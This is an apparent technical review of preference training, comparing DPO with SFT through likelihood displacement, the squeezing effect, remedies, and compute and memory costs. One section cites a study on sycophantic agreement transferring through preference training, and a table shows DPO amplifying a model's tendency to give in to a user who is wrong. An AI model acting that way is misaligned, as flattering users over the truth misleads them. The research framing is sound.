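| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Gaining tokens with a similar meaning | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No" | variants of "Yes" |
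| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is benign because the model still outputs a form of yes. The fall for OLMo-1B under "No over Never" is catastrophic because training on a preference between two negative answers made the model more likely to answer yes. Displacement also occurred without the SFT phase and with the IPO loss in place of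 the DPO loss.

So the chosen answer's probability can fall without any of the causes described earlier. Those causes may still make the fall larger, and Razin and colleagues show in their theory how extra training examples can add to it.

### Why "Yes" gains when "No" beats "Never"

The cause in these experiments is how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each vocabulary token $v$ has its own vector $W_v$, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the dot product $W_v \cdot h$. Every token's logit uses the same $h$, so changing $h$ to adjust one token's logit also affects the others.

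A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Token $v$'s logit then changes in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_w - W_l)$. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may be only weakly aligned with $W_w$.

Suppose one coordinate of these vectors records how affirmative a token is, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", and the vectors for "No" and "Never" are otherwise identical. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves $h$ one unit in the affirmative direction.

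| Token | Before | Logit change | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No" (chosen) | 0.85 | −1 | 0.53 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.05 | −2 | 0.01 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | +1 | 0.46 |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, as the loss requires, and most of the lost probability has gone to "Yes".

This example holds the token vectors fixed. In training they also change, which raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's, much as in the case with independent logits. Whether the chosen token's probability falls depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that a larger $W_w \cdot W_l$ pushes its log-probability further down, as do other probable tokens whose vectors point more strongly along $W_w - W_l$. The tokens whose vectors point most strongly along that direction gain the most.

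### Finding the pairs responsible

For longer answers, similarity between hidden embeddings matters too. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen answer to get a vector $H_w$, do the same for the rejected answer to get $H_l$, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the gradient condition above, an overlap minus the chosen answer's own squared length, but it needs only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients. It is an approximation because the derivation treats hidden embeddings as freely trainable parameters, considers only the immediate change in probability, and substitutes 1 for a set of coefficients that can lie between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues justify this substitution by measuring the coefficients, which were mostly positive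 across their models and datasets.

The CHES score predicted displacement well. Each model was trained separately on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points in the CHES ranking. In every case, the chosen answers' log-probabilities fell more on subsets with higher scores, and they rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the answers and the dot product of their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the falls.

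Answer length could account for some of this success. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different answers are positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. If every dot product were 1, a 20-token chosen answer and a 30-token rejected one would score 20 × 30 − 20 × 20 = 200. Swapping the lengths would give −300, although the answers would be just as similar. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues therefore also defined a version of the score that divides by length and used it in their refusal experiment.

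### Training a model to refuse and getting the opposite

An experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that displacement can do real damage. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. When both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

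After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Safety training often has to be balanced against helpfulness, but these runs used no helpfulness data.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, which is the "No over Never" situation with full-length answers. Such a pair indicates which refusal is better but not whether to refuse. If both answers open with the same apology, those tokens cancel out of the DPO gradient, so nothing in the loss keeps their probability up. SFT on the preferred refusals would train all of those tokens, and its loss would rise if the refusals became less likely.

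Training only on pairs of two non-refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training on pairs of two refusals. Both kinds of pair tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and DPO on these raised the refusal rates. Training on all the pairs with an SFT term added to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusals more. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers, written by a varied group of models, caused no displacement. Filtering worked when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more, so a developer would have to discard at least 85% of a dataset like this one. Razin and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering helps with general instruction following. They think displacement may often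 be benign there, given how well DPO has worked.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Danica Sutherland traced a related problem to the reversed SFT step on the rejected answer. That step raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase. Here is one large reversed step on a rejected token, with a learning rate of 2 and independent logits.

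| Token | Before | Logit change | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable | 0.60 | +1.2 | 0.797 |
| Chosen | 0.20 | +0.4 | 0.119 |
| Another token | 0.15 | +0.3 | 0.081 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | −1.9 | 0.003 |

The rejected token's probability falls by less than 0.05, but the most probable token's probability rises by almost 0.20. The rest of that increase comes from the other tokens, including the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

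In the full DPO step, the reversed half acts alone only at positions in the rejected answer after the first token where the two answers differ. Updates from those positions can still affect the chosen answer's probability because the model uses the same parameters for both answers.

Squeezing is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on models that take images as well as text, calls such answers easy negatives and argues that the loss on pairs containing them is small, but that DPO's weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the rejected answer's gradient.

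Some researchers use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes them, using "squeezing" when probability concentrates on the model's most confident outputs and a separate term when the probabilities of both answers fall. Experiments by Razin and colleagues support the distinction. Their chosen tokens started with average probabilities of 0.65 to 0.99, so they were usually already the most probable tokens. Those probabilities fell, although squeezing alone would have raised them.

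### Chosen answers under SFT and DPO

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) tracked the same kinds of answers under both losses. They trained small coding models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, on 2,500 examples. Every 100 updates, they measured the average log-probability of several answers to 500 of the training prompts. For a task about correct code, the answers were the chosen and rejected ones and close variants of each. For a task about efficient code, they added solutions that were more efficient or less efficient than the chosen one.

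In experiments by Yin and colleagues, the chosen answers became steadily more probable under SFT. Under DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less probable, and the rejected answers and their variants fell the most. Even when SFT came first, the chosen answers' probability began to fall once DPO started. They attribute this pattern to squeezing, in which the lost probability goes to whatever output was already most likely.

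They argue that the harm depends on the task. If the chosen program is known to be correct, moving probability away from it gains nothing. If it is only the fastest program found so far, the model's preferred output might be even faster. However, the more efficient solutions they tracked also lost probability under DPO.

The chosen answer's probability can also fall when DPO works as intended. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 for "blue.", 0.5 for "grey." and 0 for "green.", "grey." is the chosen answer in most pairs with "green.", because labellers usually prefer it. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy still cuts its probability from 0.3 to 0.01, since "blue." has a higher reward. A fall in the chosen answer's log-probability is therefore a useful warning sign, but a developer has to look at what the model writes in place of that answer to know whether something has gone wrong.

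Once the probability of a chosen answer starts to fall during DPO training, it may keep falling. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO for four epochs on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen answers that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three.

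### Changing the divergence

Pipano and colleagues trace part of the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The penalty on each such answer is its reference probability times $f(t) = t \log t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This function is zero at $t = 1$ and lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The full KL divergence also counts the probability that moves to other answers, but the restricted penalty doesn't, so it is lowest when each answer in the dataset has 37% of its reference probability. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as any answer in it, this objective's optimum gives every answer in the data, chosen or rejected, at most 37% of its reference probability.

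The proposed remedy, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In the loss, this amounts to dividing beta by $t$ separately for each answer. When an answer's probability halves, its effective beta doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. SquaredPO also limits how far the loss raises the chosen answer's probability, because the answer's score, $\beta \log t / t$, peaks when the answer is about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference model.

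In the same four-epoch experiment, only 4.21% of the chosen answers whose probability fell in the first epoch continued to lose probability. The chosen answers still became less probable on average, but by much less than under DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries to those of the starting model. It includes χPO, an earlier variant that adds a second penalty to the KL divergence.

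| Loss | $f$ is lowest at | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

The further the minimum lies from 1, the more the model deteriorates with extra training, as the theory suggests. SquaredPO avoids this deterioration, but it never clearly beat the starting model, and after one epoch DPO was slightly ahead, within the margin of error. A developer who stops DPO early would therefore gain little from switching. The main experiment also used a beta of 0.01, a tenth of the common default. Pipano and colleagues prove only that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to resist displacement, not that it is sufficient.

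### Rebalancing the two halves

The gradient condition suggests a more direct remedy, which is to give the chosen half of the step more weight than the rejected half. Let $k$ be the ratio of the two weights, $r$ the length of the rejected answer's gradient divided by the chosen answer's, and $c$ the cosine between them. If $c$ is positive, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected answer doesn't rise when

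$$c\,r \;\le\; k \;\le\; r/c$$

DPO always has $k = 1$. In the example with gradients of length 1 and 3 and a cosine of 0.5, $k$ would have to lie between 1.5 and 6, so DPO gives the chosen half too little weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two halves during training to bring the ratio into the band. It works with several existing losses. They report that it often stops the chosen answer's probability from falling and improves benchmark results in several settings.

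Another option is a loss with separate terms for the two answers. One such loss, DIL-BCE, weights the rejected answer's part of the gradient by the sigmoid of that answer's log-ratio. Once the log-ratio reaches −5, the weight is below 0.01, regardless of the chosen answer's log-ratio. When Chen, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO and with DIL-BCE, DIL-BCE lowered the rejected answers' probability without lowering the chosen answers' probability the way DPO did.

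The simplest version is DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues, which multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.5 makes $k$ equal to 2, which would be enough in the example, but a factor of 0.9 makes it only 1.1, which would not. Smaller factors protect the chosen answer better but separate the two answers less, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a factor fairly close to 1. In their tests with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, DPO-Shift could outperform DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. At a factor of 0, the rejected answer drops out of the loss, and the method becomes SFT on the chosen answer with a weight that shrinks as that answer becomes more probable.

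### Changing the optimiser or the use of similar pairs

Another option is to keep the DPO loss and change how the optimiser minimises it. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model in which only the output layer learns. They split the gap between the model's predictions and the target into components, each with its own curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes in that direction. An ordinary training step shrinks each component, while a reversed step multiplies it by a factor above 1 that grows with the curvature. The components with the highest curvature therefore grow fastest, which Luo and colleagues identify as the source of squeezing.

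Sharpness-aware minimisation computes the gradient at parameters shifted slightly from their current values. If the shift is in the right direction, this slows the growth along high-curvature components. The standard method nearly doubles the computation needed for training, so Luo and colleagues shift only the output layer, which adds almost no computation.

They first reproduced squeezing in a toy problem with three classes. After training the model on class 0, they applied reversed steps to class 1. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 both fell, and only that of class 0 rose, although no step had targeted class 2. They then tracked answers during preference training with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. With sharpness-aware minimisation, the chosen answers became more probable, the rejected ones fell more slowly, and the model's most probable answers stopped gaining probability. The output-layer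 version of this method also improved DPO's benchmark results with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT.

Most of these methods still train on similar pairs through a margin, whereas CHES filtering discards them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a pair unsuitable for a margin-based loss can still contain useful information. Its method uses such pairs to judge small trial perturbations. A perturbation is good if it makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, whereas a margin can grow even when the chosen answer becomes less probable.

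## What does each loss cost in computation and memory?

A DPO step takes about 2.7 times as many operations as an SFT step on answers of the same length, because DPO processes two answers and also runs the reference model on both. DPO also needs more memory, although developers can avoid keeping a second copy of the model.

### One training step in order

An SFT step runs the model forward over the prompt and the answer to get a logit for every vocabulary token at every position. It then computes the cross-entropy on the answer's tokens, runs a backward pass to get the gradient, and passes the gradient to the optimiser.

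Hugging Face's *Training customization*, a guide to its TRL library, prints the code for a close variant of DPO. The variant replaces the sigmoid loss with another function of the same log-ratios, so everything before the last line of code also applies to standard DPO:

1. The program runs the policy on a batch that holds the chosen answers followed by the rejected ones.
2. It runs the reference model on the same batch, without storing what a backward pass would need.
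3. For each model, it looks up the log-probability of every token in the batch, drops the prompt tokens and sums the rest over each answer.
4. It splits the sums into chosen and rejected and subtracts to get the difference between the two log-ratios.
5. It computes the loss.

The backward pass then goes through the policy only.

### Counting operations

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass takes about four, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer.

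For a model with $N$ parameters and an answer of $T$ tokens, an SFT step takes $2NT$ operations for the forward pass and $4NT$ for the backward pass, or $6NT$ in total. In DPO, the policy's forward and backward passes over two answers take $12NT$ operations and the reference model's two forward passes add $4NT$, for a total of $16NT$. With 8 billion parameters and 500-token answers, SFT takes 24 trillion operations and DPO takes 64 trillion.

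The reference model never changes, so the program can compute its log-probabilities once and reuse them. Over three epochs, the default in TRL, DPO then takes $3 \times 12NT + 4NT = 40NT$ operations and SFT takes $18NT$, so the ratio falls to about 2.2. In a single epoch, the program uses each reference value only once, so storing it saves no operations.

Two common ways of saving memory also change the amount of computation. Gradient checkpointing, which TRL turns on by default for DPO, discards most of the policy's intermediate values and recomputes them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward pass. Low-rank adapters freeze the original weights and train small additions to them, so the program can skip computing gradients for the frozen weights, which is about half the work of the backward pass.

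| Setting | SFT, per example and epoch | DPO, per pair and epoch | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full training | $6NT$ | $16NT$ | 2.7 |
| Full training, stored reference values, three epochs | $6NT$ | $13.3NT$ | 2.2 |
| Full training with gradient checkpointing | $8NT$ | $20NT$ | 2.5 |
| Low-rank adapters | $4NT$ | $12NT$ | 3.0 |

DPO is relatively more expensive with adapters because they make the backward pass cheaper but leave the reference model's forward passes as they were.

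These counts leave out the prompt. The model has to process it even though the loss doesn't include its tokens, and in DPO it does so once for each answer. With a 1,000-token prompt and 200-token answers, SFT takes $7{,}200N$ floating-point operations and DPO takes $19{,}200N$. Both are six times the computation for the answers alone, so the ratio is still about 2.7. Processing the shared prompt once for both answers would lower it to about 1.6.

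The counts also apply only when the two answers are equally long. If the rejected answer is three times as long as the chosen one, DPO takes 5.3 times as much computation as SFT on the chosen answer. Padding can add more when a batch mixes short and long answers, and TRL has an option to avoid it by joining the sequences end to end. Attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones, adds operations that grow with the square of the length, but for a model of this size they are a small share of the total until the text reaches many thousands of tokens.

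In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, $N$ should count only the parameters that a token uses, but memory depends on the total number of parameters. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training such models with up to 1.2 trillion parameters. A reference copy of a model that size would take 2.4 TB at two bytes per parameter.

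### Whole runs

DPO takes more computation per example than supervised fine-tuning, but the DPO stage of training can still take less in total. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on fine-tuning Llama 3.1, gives the hardware and time for both stages.

| Model | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 32 GPUs for 6 hours (192 GPU-hours) | 8 GPUs for 10 hours (80 GPU-hours) |
| 70B | 64 GPUs for 50 hours (3,200 GPU-hours) | 64 GPUs for 19 hours (1,216 GPU-hours) |

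SFT ran for two epochs on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, and DPO ran for one epoch on sequences of up to 2,048. The two stages also used different datasets, so the table can't be used to test the ratio of 2.7. But it suggests that the amount of data and the number of epochs can affect a developer's bill more than the choice of loss.

### What fills the memory

A reference copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the developer gives TRL a model's name without a number format, TRL loads the model in 32-bit precision, and the reference copy would take 32 GB.

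When developers train every parameter in a common setup with the AdamW optimiser, storing the reference log-probabilities and removing the reference model from memory saves about 11% of the total before activations. The policy needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weights, two for the gradients, and twelve for a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages. For 8 billion parameters, that is 128 GB, and the reference model adds 16 GB. Lambert writes that running both models together doubles the memory used and that storing the log-probabilities cuts the peak by 50%, but those figures are right only for the weights.

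Activations are the intermediate values that a forward pass stores for the backward pass. DPO needs roughly twice as much activation memory for a pair of equally long answers as supervised fine-tuning needs for one. The reference model adds little to this memory because the program can discard its activations layer by layer.

Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use. In a controlled comparison by Tao and colleagues, recomputing every block cut activation memory by nearly two thirds and peak memory by about a quarter, but slowed training by about a fifth. The comparison used mixture-of-experts training, so the proportions may differ for an ordinary model.

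The *Tulu 3* team also saved memory by running the chosen and rejected answers through the policy separately instead of in one batch. This mainly reduces temporary working memory, because the loss depends on both answers and the program must still store what the backward pass needs for each. The training losses were nearly identical to those of the standard method.

The logits can take several gigabytes by themselves. NVIDIA warns that standard DPO code builds a full table of logits for both the policy and the reference model, with one entry for every vocabulary token at every position of every answer. TRL's default batch of eight pairs makes 16 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens each. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and four bytes per logit, each table takes up to 8.4 GB. An option in NVIDIA's library computes the logits for 256 tokens at a time and keeps only the log-probabilities the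 loss needs. SFT builds the same kind of table, but for half as many sequences and without a reference model.

### Storing the reference log-probabilities

DPO needs only two numbers from the reference model for each pair, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. The program can compute and save them for the whole dataset before training, then remove the reference model from memory. This pass can use larger batches than training because it computes no gradients. In TRL, the `precompute_ref_log_probs` setting enables it and is off by default.

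The stored reference log-probabilities take up almost no space. The 8B model in *Tulu 3* was trained on 271,409 pairs, and storing two four-byte numbers for each pair takes about 2 MB.

Other methods that compare a model with a frozen reference can need far more storage. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) adds a KL penalty to fine-tuning so that a model keeps its safety behaviour. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, so the cache must hold a full set of logits for each token. If the 271,409 pairs had 500-token answers, this cache would take about 70 TB at two bytes per logit.

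Stored values are valid only if the reference model would give the same result every time, so TRL can't use them when the reference model is updated during training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, would also make the values vary from pass to pass, but TRL disables it by default in both models. According to Hugging Face, precomputing also doesn't work with streamed datasets or with Liger Kernel, a set of optimised GPU routines that the company credits with cutting memory use by 60%.

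A developer who keeps the reference model loaded can reduce its memory use from 16 GB to about 8 GB by loading it in 8-bit precision, which TRL supports. The rounding changes the model's log-probabilities slightly, so the log-ratios would no longer start at exactly zero.

### Switching off the adapters

Low-rank adapters can remove the need for both the copy and the stored values. The program adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it adapts, and trains only the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

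The original weights stay frozen, so the model without its adapters is the same as it was before training. PyTorch's `disable_adapter` function uses this for DPO. It disables every adapter while the program runs the base model as the reference, then turns them back on.

When DPO trains only adapters, the frozen base weights need no gradients or optimiser averages, so a separate reference copy would double the memory for weights. Switching off the adapters to get the reference model's outputs avoids this copy, but DPO still runs the reference forward passes at every step.

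If the developer also used an adapter for SFT, switching off that adapter gives the pretrained model, which may not be the intended reference. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes two solutions. The developer can load the model twice, each time with the SFT adapter, but Hugging Face calls this "very inefficient". The developer can also merge the SFT adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter on top, so that switching off the new one gives the SFT model.

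### The cost of the data

SFT and DPO both compute the probabilities of existing answers, and neither generates text during training. All the tokens of an existing answer can be processed at once. Generating an answer takes a similar number of operations but is much slower, because the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

Unlike DPO, PPO samples new answers throughout training. In one experiment for *Tulu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. PPO's average score was slightly lower, although the team had not tuned PPO's reward model. Generating answers accounts for only part of the extra machine time, since PPO also trains a second network to predict rewards.

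SFT needs one good answer per prompt. The Tulu 3 team kept existing answers by people or strong models, and used GPT-4o to replace answers from weaker models and supply missing ones. DPO needs two answers per prompt and a judgement of which is better. In the team's main procedure, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and the team drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Each pair therefore required four answers and sixteen ratings.

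Developers can get more preference pairs from the same answers by using each answer in more than one pair. For their film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings and used all six possible pairs of each four, which gave 150,000 pairs from 100,000 completions. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the experiment needed no human labels.

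Extra pairs made from existing answers may add little, however. *Tulu 3* expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by combining the existing answers in more ways, and average performance stayed about the same. Adding new prompts did help, but each one needs new answers and judgements.

Using a cheaper judge seems to be a safer way to save money. When the team labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with five different models, the resulting DPO models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. DPO data can be cheaper than SFT data when people do the work, since their judgements are often easier to collect than their demonstrations, but it can be more expensive when a strong model can write the demonstrations.

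### What the logs show

TRL's SFT log shows the average cross-entropy per token, which directly tracks the probability of the training answers. It also shows the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct, and the entropy of its predictions, which measures how spread out they are.

A DPO run logs these quantities too, with the DPO loss in place of the cross-entropy. It also logs the average logits, log-probabilities and implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the average margin, and the reward accuracy.

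Margin and reward accuracy are natural metrics to watch because they should rise as the policy learns the preferences. But the margin is a difference between two changes, and the accuracy records only whether that difference is positive for each pair. With beta at 0.1, the log would show these values for two of the states from the first section's worked pair.

| Logged quantity | Both answers fall | Only the chosen answer rises |
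| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Margin | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | −1.2 | 0 |
| Log-probability, chosen | −42 | −30 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −50 | −38 |

You can't tell from the first two rows whether the policy has made the chosen answer less probable or far more probable. A drop in the chosen answer's probability is not unusual, since Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less probable, not by making chosen ones more probable.

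The sign of the chosen answer's implicit reward shows whether the answer has become more or less probable than it was under the reference model. Finding how probable it is now requires its log-probability.

The implicit reward often shows a trend more clearly than the average log-probability of whole answers. The average log-probability drops whenever a batch contains longer answers, even if the model hasn't changed. The implicit reward is less affected because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same answers. Both measures are averaged over many pairs, though, so the average implicit reward can be near zero even when some chosen answers have become much more probable and others very unlikely.

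## What do models learn when both losses are trained on the same answers?

SFT can use the chosen answer in each preference pair as a demonstration. A developer can therefore train one model with DPO on the pairs and another with SFT on the chosen answers alone, then compare the two. This removes the biggest difference between most SFT and DPO runs, which is that they use different datasets, but it doesn't isolate the loss completely because only DPO uses the rejected answers.

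Rafailov and colleagues (2023) compared the two losses on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from a model that had already been through SFT on human-written summaries. More SFT on the chosen summaries didn't significantly improve the model. After DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected summaries, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. The experiment doesn't show why more SFT failed to help, but the chosen summaries may have been no better than what the model could already write.

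### Counting bold headings

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility using the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count, as the measure of quality. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with exact numbers of headings, checked the counts, and collected 16,384 training examples. They then trained the same model on these answers and gave it new prompts that asked for bold sections without saying how many.

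| Training | Answers used | Average headings afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 5.9 |
| SFT | Nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT | Three headings | 4.4 |
| SFT | Two headings | 2.9 |
| DPO | Three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO | Two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO | Three preferred to three | 6.1 |

A three-heading answer has fewer headings than what the model already writes, so imitating it lowers the count. DPO used three-heading answers as the chosen half of each pair and raised the count almost fourteenfold. The control runs show that this increase depends on the data. Reversing the labels cut the count to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal heading counts left it almost unchanged.

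A simple model of the policy reproduces the contrast. Suppose the number of headings $k$ initially has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5.9, and training can only multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda k}$ and renormalise. SFT on three-heading answers then has its lowest loss when the average count is 3. In DPO, the log-ratios of a three-heading and a two-heading answer differ by $\lambda$, so the margin is $\beta\lambda$ and the loss keeps falling as $\lambda$ rises. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a $\lambda$ of only 2.6 raises the average to 81.1 headings. The DPO loss would have fallen only from 0.69 to 0.57, so gradient descent would keep raising the average.

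The simple model correctly predicts the direction of change in every DPO run, but it predicts an average of only 9 headings after SFT on nine-heading answers, while the measured average was 24.6. Geng and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings on a validation set. If they picked the settings that gave the most headings, that would have inflated both 24.6 and 81.1.

The result of 81.1 is a success by the chosen measure, but it also shows a risk in the method. In an answer that Geng and colleagues print, the trained model made nearly every word a heading, which left the text barely readable. No pair in the data compared 80 headings with 6, or even 4 with 3. The pairs established only that three headings were better than two, and the model extended the pattern. If readers liked three headings best, the same pairs would still be correct, but the resulting model would be useless.

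### The two targets when each side has one author

In the bold-heading experiment, one model wrote all the answers. In most of the experiments that follow, one model writes all the chosen answers, with distribution $p_c$, and a weaker model writes all the rejected answers, with distribution $p_r$. SFT on the chosen answers trains a model toward $p_c$.

To find DPO's target, take a pair made up of answers $a$ and $b$ and ask how likely it is that $a$ was the chosen one. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

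$$\frac{p_c(a)\,p_r(b)}{p_c(a)\,p_r(b) + p_c(b)\,p_r(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(p_c/p_r)$ as the reward, a point that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use to predict which habits a model will pick up. Putting this reward into the closed-form optimum gives DPO's target:

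$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Only the chosen model's level relative to the rejected model's matters here. The table applies both targets to three invented traits, each treated as the only difference between answers.

| Trait | Student before training | Chosen model | Rejected model | SFT target | DPO target, beta 1 |
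| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solves the problem | 70% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Gives in to a user who is wrong | 12% | 9% | 3% | 9% | 30% |
| Uses an outdated fact | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

SFT moves the student to the chosen model's level, even if that is worse than where the student started. DPO moves the student in the direction in which the chosen model differs from the rejected one. This takes the student past the chosen model on the first two traits and leaves the third unchanged. So DPO can keep a good student from picking up a weakness that both models share, but it amplifies a weakness that is more common in the chosen model than in the rejected one, even if the student started with more of it than the chosen model.

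The formula is exact only for the summed loss with an unrestricted policy and unlimited data. It also doesn't apply to answers that neither model produces. For example, an answer with 80 headings has zero probability under both models, so the ratio is undefined.

### Weak answers for a stronger student

The delta learning hypothesis is that preference training on some natural preference pairs can improve a model even though the chosen answers are no better than the model's own and SFT on them would hurt or at best not help. "Delta" refers to the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair.

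Geng and colleagues tested it on general ability with UltraFeedback. They removed every answer written by a model rated about as high as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or higher on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The best model left was Vicuna-33B. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. In another experiment, the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the chosen answers and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, so no chosen answer could be better than what the 8B model already produced.

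| Student | Data | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO with labels reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B | Filtered UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | |
| Llama 8B | Filtered UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | |
| Llama 8B | Own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

The ordering fits the hypothesis every time, but most of the gap between DPO and SFT arises because SFT makes the model worse. On the filtered data, SFT lowered the 8B model's overall score by 7.8 points, while DPO raised it by 0.6. The largest drops under SFT were on AlpacaEval 2, from 24.9 to 8.9, and on a test of following precise instructions, from 78.2 to 59.9. Scores on a coding test and a reasoning test each fell by less than a point. The 8B model seems to have copied the weaker models' way of answering more than it lost the ability to reason or program.

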